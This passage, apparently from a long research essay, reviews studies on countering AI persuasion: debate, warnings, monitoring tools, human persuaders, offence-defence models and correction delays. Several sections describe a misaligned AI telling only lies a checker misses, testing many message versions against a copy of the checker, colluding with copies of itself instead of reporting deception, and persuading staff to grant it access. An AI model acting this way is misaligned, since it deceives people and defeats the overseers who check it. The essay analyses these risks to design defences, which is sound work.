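The first and last rows combine the results that Rahman and colleagues report for people who began right and people who began wrong. On these figures, debate beats a single adviser only if that adviser is wrong more than about 30% of the time. A politician whose AI is right 99% of the time would do worse on average by hearing a debate about everything, so debate is better seen as a safeguard for the rare occasion when the adviser is lying. Debate can lower accuracy because the rules force the second AI to oppose the first even when the first is right. A defender free to agree would avoid much of this harm, as long as it could recognise which claims to challenge.

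A lone adviser can do so much harm partly because it controls what people see. According to the review in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that many of the errors people made with a single human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same material can point out what is missing, which is the kind of answer needed when statements are true but misleading.

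A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger debaters and less familiar questions. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about developments such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and 507 people gave judgements across five experiments. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among participants who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

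Guessing could explain part of the 16-point rise, because the debate group began below the 50% that guessing would produce. Tossing a coin for the second answer would have raised their score by almost nine points. The percentages also imply that only about 90 people read the debate and about 80 had a single adviser, so the gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. Still, together with the larger gap that Rahman and colleagues found, the result makes it fairly likely that an opponent helps.

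Combining several people's judgements helped more. When group members each read the debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another before voting did not improve accuracy further. An organisation facing an important decision could easily do the same by having several officials hear both sides and vote before they confer.

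### When the judge is another AI

People will not have time to judge every dispute between AI systems, so developers would like weaker AIs to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues' results are much less encouraging for AI judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, reading the debate made it slightly less likely to answer correctly.

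Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps mainly when it gives the judge information it lacks. The AI judges probably already knew many of the answers from their training, so they had little to gain from the argument and could still be misled by it. This fits earlier experiments, in which debates helped weaker AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but often failed to help when everyone had the same information. The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters may matter too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research comparing four ways for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the gap grew.

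Using panels of AI judges did not easily solve the problem. In three-member panels of copies of one model, lone dissenters gave in to the majority more often when they were right (26% of the time) than when they were wrong (18%). In panels of different models, this pattern reversed, with correct dissenters giving in 19% of the time and mistaken ones 26%.

### Warnings about the source

A defender who does not know what an AI has told someone cannot rebut it, but may still be able to warn that person about the AI. Several experiments have tested such warnings, and the results vary widely with the warning's wording.

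Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label of the kind European rules encourage. The label failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, and the effect on them was about half as large, at 6.3 points.

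A general warning can make people more resistant to AI persuasion, even if they don't know the AI's exact instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and that someone can prompt them to manipulate people. The warning cut persuasion by about 46%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable benefit.

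The third experiment, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), tested the effect of challenging the AI's political neutrality. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of a common misconception they held about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

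| What people learned before the conversation | Change in the AI's persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| That the content was AI-generated | None detected |
| That AI can be biased, though developers try to correct this | None detected |
| That this AI's training data favoured the opposing party | −23% |
| The same, with details about the company's chief executive | −28% |
| That AI can have motives and that people can prompt it to manipulate | −46% |
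| That this AI had instructions to persuade them and hide it | About −50% |

These results come from studies that used different models and topics, so the exact order means little. But only the last four of the six warnings gave people a reason to think that the AI was working against them. A warning's effect seems to depend on whether people suspect a motive.

The transcripts and surveys suggest that people argued with the AI rather than simply ignoring it. The strongest warning of political bias led them to write more and argue back more, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also reported more counterarguing when they knew the chatbot's instructions. A warning weakens persuasion but doesn't prevent it, since the AI still changed some minds in both cases.

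A second AI could also warn users during a conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a program that monitors a chat and alerts the user when it detects flattery, favouritism towards a brand or another manipulative tactic. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used such tactics. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the program and 53.7% with simple alerts. Neither explaining the tactics beforehand nor making people write a response to each alert clearly helped.

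Each group had only about 30 people, so this evidence is preliminary, and people still followed more than half of the bad advice. But it is one of the few tests of a defender that works at the same time as the attacker, which is what the politician with a treacherous assistant would need. When the researchers asked participants to flag suspicious messages, 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The alerts changed what people did without making them better at spotting the tactics, so the protection would probably disappear if someone switched the program off.

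### What distrust costs honest AI

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting false beliefs, and the warning made those corrections less effective. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest version. The warning also slightly lowered participants' trust in chatbots generally and their support for politicians who use AI to learn about policy.

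DiGiuseppe and Robison did this without saying anything false about Altman. Republicans saw him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and learned about his donations to Democrats. Democrats saw him with Trump and learned about his million-dollar donation to Trump's inauguration. An attacker could discredit an honest AI in the same way, by telling each audience facts it will dislike. Fact-checking would not counter this, because the claims would be true.

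Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning. That is encouraging, but they did not test whether the warning also makes accurate AI less persuasive, and they say future work should. There is reason to expect it would, because in the studies by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued. If trust causes this effect, a warning that reduces trust should make people harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

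The earlier example of an attacker and a defender shows when this is worth doing. Each could move a listener ten points, but the attacker reached everyone while the defender reached 40%. Suppose distrust halves an AI's effect.

| Which AI people distrust | Attacker's effect | Defender's effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Both | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Only the attacker | +5 | −4 | +1 |
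| Only the defender | +10 | −2 | +8 |

General distrust halves the net effect but can't reverse it. This helps when the attacker has the greater reach, as here. If their reach were swapped, the defender would lead by six points, and general distrust would cut that lead to three. Warning everyone about all AI is therefore reasonable as an emergency measure where manipulation is common and honest AI is scarce, but it does harm where most AI advice is accurate. Distrust directed only at the attacker's system works far better, but the attacker has the same incentive to direct it at the defender, as the last row shows.

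Using AI openly may also put honest organisations at a disadvantage. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about a campaign's plans to contact voters. People rated contact by a chatbot a little over half a point less acceptable than contact by a human on a seven-point scale, and saw it as more of a threat to their freedom. They also thought worse of the organisation responsible. This was true even when the chatbot would only provide information. They were no less willing to take part, so the disapproval might not keep them away from a manipulative chatbot. But a health agency that announces that it is using AI to answer false rumours would face this disapproval at once, while an attacker that hides its use of AI would avoid it until someone exposed it.

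The most precise warning, which showed people the chatbot's instructions, avoids much of this problem because it singles out AIs that were told to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this warning relies on the organisation running the chatbot to report its instructions accurately, and they recommend audits to check this. But even an accurate report would not reveal a misaligned AI's aim, because nobody would have given it that aim and its instructions would only ask it to be a helpful and truthful assistant.

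## Whether defenders would have equal and independent AI

In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the defender always had a capable AI. The researchers gave it a transcript and told it to correct the attacking AI. A real defender might have no AI, or one that is weaker than the attacking AI, shares its blind spots, or tends to help it rather than expose it.

### Answering an AI by hand

A newspaper or ministry without AI would have to rely on people to answer an AI attacker. The best evidence on how well they would do comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed a British policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which.

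| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of these people had strong reasons to try and time to prepare. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed to change strangers' minds. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone would argue about, each did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. No layperson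 or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Coaching helped very little. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

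AI also did better than human canvassers at raising donations. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI was more persuasive than coached debaters until Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limit, the estimated difference in persuasiveness was zero, give or take 1.7 points. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted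 for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%, so accuracy doesn't seem to have been what made claims persuasive. Participants were also hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

Rebutting an AI claim by claim would be slow. If checking a claim takes ten minutes, checking all 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation takes more than six hours. A fact-checker can check only the few claims that matter most, but the listener would have little reason to discount the rest. It would also be hard for human debaters to reach as many people as an AI. At 14 minutes per conversation, one debater could hold about 34 conversations in an eight-hour day, so matching an AI that had talked to 100,000 people would take almost 3,000 working days.

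Some features of the experiments made people look less persuasive than they might be in a real office. Nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A press office with prepared answers would be faster, and an adviser who talks to a minister in person can say far more than someone typing 54 words every minute and a half. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may not outperform people whom the audience already knows and trusts. A longtime adviser who gets to speak would therefore have a better chance against AI than a world champion debater.

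An organisation can also slow the AI down. Capping an office assistant's messages at 50 words might remove its advantage over human colleagues, but would also make it much less useful. Even the slowed AI moved opinion by nearly ten points.

Both sides' influence fades over time. After five to ten months, most of the AI's effect had faded, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer distinguish from zero. A defender working without AI could therefore lose one argument about a vote next year without much harm, but not one about a decision this week.

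### When both sides have a capable model

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, come closest to testing a contest between equal AIs in real elections. They ran the American experiment that Vargiu and Nai describe, then repeated the design before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of two leading candidates. The main result is the gap between the two groups' preferences afterwards, on a scale from 0 (preferring one candidate) to 100 (preferring the other).

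| Election | Participants in the experiment | Distance between the two groups (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

Each ten-point distance is the sum of two effects in opposite directions. In Canada, the chatbot for Mark Carney moved people about 4.6 points toward him, and the one for Pierre Poilievre moved them 5.2 points toward Poilievre. In Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5.2 points. If such effects simply add, a Canadian who talked to both chatbots would end up less than a point from where they started. This is only a prediction, because every participant heard just one side.

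The two sides were less evenly matched in the United States. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell University's account of the research, reports that chatbots that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris but likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards Trump. The technology was the same in both cases, and the effects may have differed because one group of voters was easier to move.

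Accuracy did not determine which side's chatbot was more persuasive. Waldron reports that chatbots for the right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, yet in Canada and Poland they were about as persuasive as their rivals. But the chatbots did need claims that *sounded* factual. When Lin and colleagues told them not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the groups shrank to about four points in Canada and two in Poland, and the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters about three points towards his opponent.

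Lin and colleagues found larger and more lopsided effects on a question without a party label, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up almost 23 points more supportive than those who heard the case against. A chatbot moved strong opponents about 15 points towards the measure, compared with a control group, but moved strong supporters only about six points away from it. These groups were small and held different views to begin with, so the chatbots may have been equally good at persuading. Even with identical models, though, an attacker arguing the easier side of such a question could beat a defender.

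Defenders may also have a different model from the attacker. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The models argued about raising the minimum wage and about letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. In the first experiment, all four models were more persuasive than a real campaign advertisement on immigration, with an average effect of 20.3 percentage points compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. The second experiment used newer models, which were told either simply to persuade or to persuade by providing information.

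| Model | Told simply to persuade | Told to use information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The figures are percentage points of agreement gained. The overall estimates are imprecise, but Claude also led Grok by six points on the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are much more precise. Choosing the wrong instruction could reduce persuasion as much as choosing the wrong model. GPT-5's effect fell by nine points when it was told to rely on information, the strategy that earlier research had recommended. A court or newspaper that sets up its first chatbot in a hurry might make this mistake, which an attacker would avoid by testing its instructions on real audiences.

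Newer models have since replaced all of these. The gap between attacker and defender could also be wider than the gap between products on sale, because a misaligned AI might first appear inside the company that trained it, while everyone outside had only older models.

Defenders might fail to counter an attack even if they have a better model than the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a highly capable AI for predicting protein structures, which might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. The paper also points out that when a field approaches a performance ceiling, nobody can stay far ahead, so the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. The same would apply to persuasion if there is a limit to how persuasive any argument can be.

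### Whether more AI favours attack or defence

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of attacking effort. Military theorists often express it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. This matters for persuasion because cheap AI would let both sides do much more of it.

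One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not already found and fixed it. Let *N* be the number of flaws, and measure each side's effort, *A* for the attacker and *D* for the defender, by how many flaws it would expect to find. If the two sides search independently, and neither can find more than *N*, the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

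With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, which eventually finds them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern whenever a fully defended point is safe, the defender can defend every point if it puts in enough effort, the attacker can find gaps before then, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

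With missiles, by contrast, an attacker can gain by firing more even if the defender matches every increase. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two missiles get through out of ten, and twenty out of a hundred. Firing more interceptors at each missile would help only up to a point, because they would start to interfere with one another.

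Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that trick people, such as phishing, for future work, so applying their theory to persuasion is an extrapolation. Some persuasion resembles the software case. If an attacker wants officials to believe that a particular audit is unnecessary, there may be a limited number of plausible false reasons to give. A defender with enough computing power could work through them in advance and circulate rebuttals. Institutions can also close gaps completely. For example, if an office requires two people to approve any new access for an AI, a story that convinces only one of them will fail.

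Mass persuasion through private conversations looks more like the missile case. A rebuttal protects only the people who hear it, so the defender needs another one for each new listener, whereas a software fix protects every user. The protection is also incomplete. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, even a thorough correction left some of the false case's effect in place. Rebuttals also interfere with one another, as interceptors do, because someone with 14 minutes cannot take in 37 claims and 37 replies.

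An attacker that needs only one success has a further advantage. Suppose any of 30 employees could give an AI the access it wants, and good defences protect each of them 98% of the time. If their chances of being fooled are independent, there is still a 45% chance that at least one gives in. Defenders would do better to reduce the number of people who can grant access than to spend the same money on making each one slightly harder to fool.

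The word "balance" can also hide differences that matter here. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use it to mean the cost of attack and defence, the damage an attack does, and how difficult each side's task is. A lie told to a minister might take few resources to rebut and still do enormous damage if the rebuttal comes a day late.

The argument that defenders would have equal AI assumes that they would pay for it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions this assumption in cybersecurity, where leading technology companies invest heavily but organisations further behind may not. Local newspapers, small regulators and most courts would probably be in the second group. Bengio and colleagues also warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that building AI for defence may speed up offensive uses and shift the balance unpredictably.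 For instance, an attacker could use a program that scores how manipulative messages are to choose the draft most likely to get through.

### Equal access without equal use

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, both parties could buy the same AI tools but used them very differently. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes Democrats as largely avoiding fabricated attack videos, betting that voters' dislike of such videos would hurt the side that used them.

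Spending on AI-generated political ads grew rapidly even within the campaign, from $80 million in early October (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*) to at least $137 million ten days later (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Greenwood reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group, had counted 220 ads, compared with almost 170 in Franz and Ridout's article. Franz and Ridout described a patchwork of state laws under which many advertisers did not have to disclose that they had used AI. More than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

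These were mostly ordinary advertisements made with AI, so they are weak evidence about chatbots, and the spending figures measure how widely campaigns showed them, not how well they worked. Their electoral effect was still unknown shortly before the vote, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, so the Democrats' bet may even have been a good one.

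The midterms are still evidence against the assumption that rivals will always match each other's tools, because one side chose to hold back in a contest it badly wanted to win. A health agency or a court would have stronger reasons for restraint, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people think worse of organisations that contact them through a chatbot. Restraint puts defenders at less of a disadvantage if they use AI where the public never talks to it, for example to search an AI assistant's logs or check a briefing before an official reads it.

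### What suppliers can decide

Even if both sides use AI equally, they may depend on the same few companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Influence would then shift to the companies, even if their customers had equal access.

Suppliers seem to have made little use of this power in ordinary politics. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, every model argued its assigned side in every conversation. In the second, the only exception was one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides. But GPT-5.2 usually refuses to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that suppliers do have this power. Such refusals help defenders when the claim is false and the supplier is honest. It would be more worrying if a company's model refused to argue for regulating that company.

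A model could also argue for both sides but do a worse job for one of them, which would be harder to notice than open refusal. Chen and colleagues found that every model in their second experiment was more persuasive when it argued for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gained 26.2 percentage points in that direction and 11.8 in the other. This does not prove that the models were biased. Each one argued against what the participant already believed, so the arguments for each side went to different people, and those who opposed the liberal position may have been easier to persuade.

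A fairer test would recruit undecided people and randomly assign which side the AI argues. An outside evaluator could run it on questions where a misaligned AI might have a stake, such as whether a company should audit its models more often. If a model were consistently more persuasive against audits than for them, while other companies' models were not, that would be a warning sign. Comparing several models matters because one side may have the better arguments. The test could still miss an AI that recognised the test and argued equally hard for both sides.

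### Several AIs with the same blind spot

A defender can protect itself against one bad supplier by asking several AIs to check the same claim. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI misses 10% of lies. Their mistakes could be independent, or half of the lies each AI misses could be ones that all of them miss.

| Number of AIs checking | Lies that all of them miss, with independent mistakes | Lies that all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
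|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

If the AIs share a blind spot, the second catches about half of what the first missed, and the next three add almost nothing. Copies of one model are the clearest case because their training is identical. Models from different companies should differ more, but they learn from much of the same text, and companies sometimes train a model on another model's output. In Carro and colleagues' AI panels, correct dissenters gave in less often among different models than among copies of one, which is some evidence that variety helps.

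The table also overstates how well the defender would do, because a misaligned AI would not pick its lies at random. If it knew about the checking system's blind spot, it could tell only lies that the system would miss. Even without knowing the blind spot in advance, an attacker with its own copy of the system could write many versions of a message and send only one that passed. If each version has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 92%. Keeping the checking system private and limiting how often anyone can test messages against it would make this harder.

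Defenders gain one advantage from having an AI similar to the attacker's. In the software model, the attacker can use only flaws the defender has failed to find, so Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same ones. Likewise, a defender whose AI resembles the attacker's is more likely to think of the same misleading arguments and prepare for them. Similar abilities therefore help the defender, as long as the two AIs do not also share false beliefs or aims. An organisation could use a copy of the suspected model to predict what it might say, and a model from another company to judge whether those claims are true.

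### Whether AIs would report one another

Unlike a shared blind spot, which is accidental, collusion involves AI systems acting together when they are meant to check one another, so a checker may recognise a lie and not report it. Copies of a misaligned model would have an obvious reason to collude if they all had the same goal. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could predict what a copy of itself would do. Keeping AIs separate is also harder than it sounds. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another.

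There is some evidence that AIs will expose each other when people tell them to. Copies of one model rebutted each other in experiments by Costello and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. However, the copies had been told to disagree, and there is no sign that they had a shared aim to protect. An AI checking another AI's work in a real office would have to notice deception on its own and then choose to report it.

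Developers could reward AIs for reporting deception, but this works only if the reward outweighs whatever an AI would gain by staying silent. Rewarding every report would also encourage false alarms, so someone would have to verify the reports. Developers could plant known deceptions in an AI's ordinary work, alongside honest work for comparison, to measure how often it reports deception and how often it wrongly flags honest work. Good results would be less reassuring if the AI could tell which deceptions were planted.

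Large numbers of AIs make collusion harder to sustain only if they decide independently. Suppose 20 AIs know about a deception and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one reports it. If all 20 are copies that reason in the same way, they may all report it or all stay silent, and the chance of any report is still 10%. A ministry that ran its assistant, document checker and security monitor on one model could be in that position without realising it, since the three products might have different names and come from different vendors.

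## Whether the answer reaches the same people in time

A defender with a capable and independent AI can still lose if its answer misses the people the attacker reached or arrives after they have acted. The formula for net effect compares averages, so it gives the same result whether or not the two messages reached the same people. For example, an attacker and a defender might each reach 500 people in an audience of 1,000 and move each listener ten points from a starting point of 50.

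| How the two audiences overlap | People who end at 60 | People who end at 50 | People who end at 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 500 people hear both sides | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Each side reaches its 500 at random | 250 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| Nobody hears both sides | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50 |

The average is the same in every row, but in the last row the attacker keeps its full effect on half of the audience. If an attacker needs a few particular people to believe something, such as the staff who can approve a request, the defender doesn't weaken the attack by persuading everyone else.

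### What it costs to get a hearing

Chen and colleagues measured both steps of persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. Once people were paying attention, chatbots persuaded them about as well as ordinary campaign messages did. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About five of those points remained a month later. The second experiment used a newer model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

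The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They advertised it on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with an offer of $1, and compared the cost with that of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
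| Chatbot advertised on Meta, unpaid | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot on a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. If each conversation costs $3.68 and one in 20 persuades someone, each persuaded voter costs about $74.

The apparent advantage of chatbots in these figures depends heavily on assumptions about how much of each survey effect would survive in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts this question about advertisements. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest answer for advertisements and assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It becomes cheaper than every chatbot in the table once it keeps slightly more than 2% of its survey effect. Chen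 and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and they noticed that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did.

The evidence about scale is stronger. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73, fewer than one in 100, said at least two things to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

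Suppose that a defender recruits people in the same way, and that accepting one invitation doesn't make anyone more likely to accept the other. About 1.1 million people would talk to each chatbot, but only about 10,000 would talk to both, so more than 99% of the people who talked to the attacker's chatbot would never hear the reply. The real overlap would probably be larger, because some people enjoy discussing politics with a chatbot and would accept both invitations, but it would have to be many times larger before the two sides' effects came close to cancelling out.

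In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), a co-author of *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argues that building a persuasive AI is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied lasted nine minutes on average, and few people would give a political chatbot that long without payment. Simon expects such obstacles to limit AI persuasion "for good and ill", so a health agency using a chatbot to correct rumours would face the same problem as a propagandist.

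This gives defenders a reason to prefer short messages. Simon reports that conversations were about 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages, so a static message that reached twice as many people would have a larger total effect. This approach may work less well for corrections. In the experiments on assassination rumours by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, a list of facts had about a seventh of a conversation's effect, so it would have to reach about seven times as many people to have the same total effect.

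The people who most need a correction may be the least willing to accept it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Resistance was a central response among the participants most invested in a theory. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, including one who told it that it took anything written down as the truth.

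People's limited attention protects them much less from an AI they already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six popular chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and someone who asks an assistant to summarise a report is already willing to read what it says. A rival AI would first have to win that person's attention. The difficulty of starting conversations limits political campaigns on both sides, but it gives a misaligned assistant an advantage over anyone outside the office who wants to contradict it.

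### How quickly public corrections arrive

On the social platform X, many corrections now come from Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm displays a note under the post only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. People who see the post after the note appears don't have to seek out the correction, which solves much of the attention problem for them.

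Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect of these notes. They followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that had a note displayed with posts that had attracted similar attention up to that moment but never had a note displayed. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

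| Kind of engagement | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life | Share that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | about 75% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | about 70% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | about 68% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | about 59% |

The notes nearly halved later reposting, but they arrived after about three quarters of the reposts that the average post would otherwise have received. Even a note that stopped all further reposting would have cut the total by only about a quarter. Most views also came before the note, and many of those viewers would never have looked at the post again. Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions when notes appeared soon after the post.

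Coverage was a bigger problem than delay. Only 16.9% of the posts in the study ever displayed a note, although someone had proposed one for every post.

Writing the note and rating it both add to the delay. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Of about 30,000 notes, 87.9% never received enough ratings for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), which also studies health notes, reports medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours for writing and 6.4 to 7.3 hours for rating. The samples may not be comparable, but they suggest writing has become faster while rating has hardly changed.

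Ordinary users respond much sooner. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), the first reply that checked a misleading post's facts came after a median of six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note. But these replies have less reach than notes. In one of the paper's comparison groups, the average post had about 950 comments, so most readers would probably not see a particular correction.

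Professional fact-checkers are slower still, according to research reviewed in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers often build on fact-checkers' work when they write about a familiar falsehood, so corrections should come fastest for claims that someone has already investigated. That gives an attacker a reason to invent new claims. Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes.

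### What AI note writers have changed

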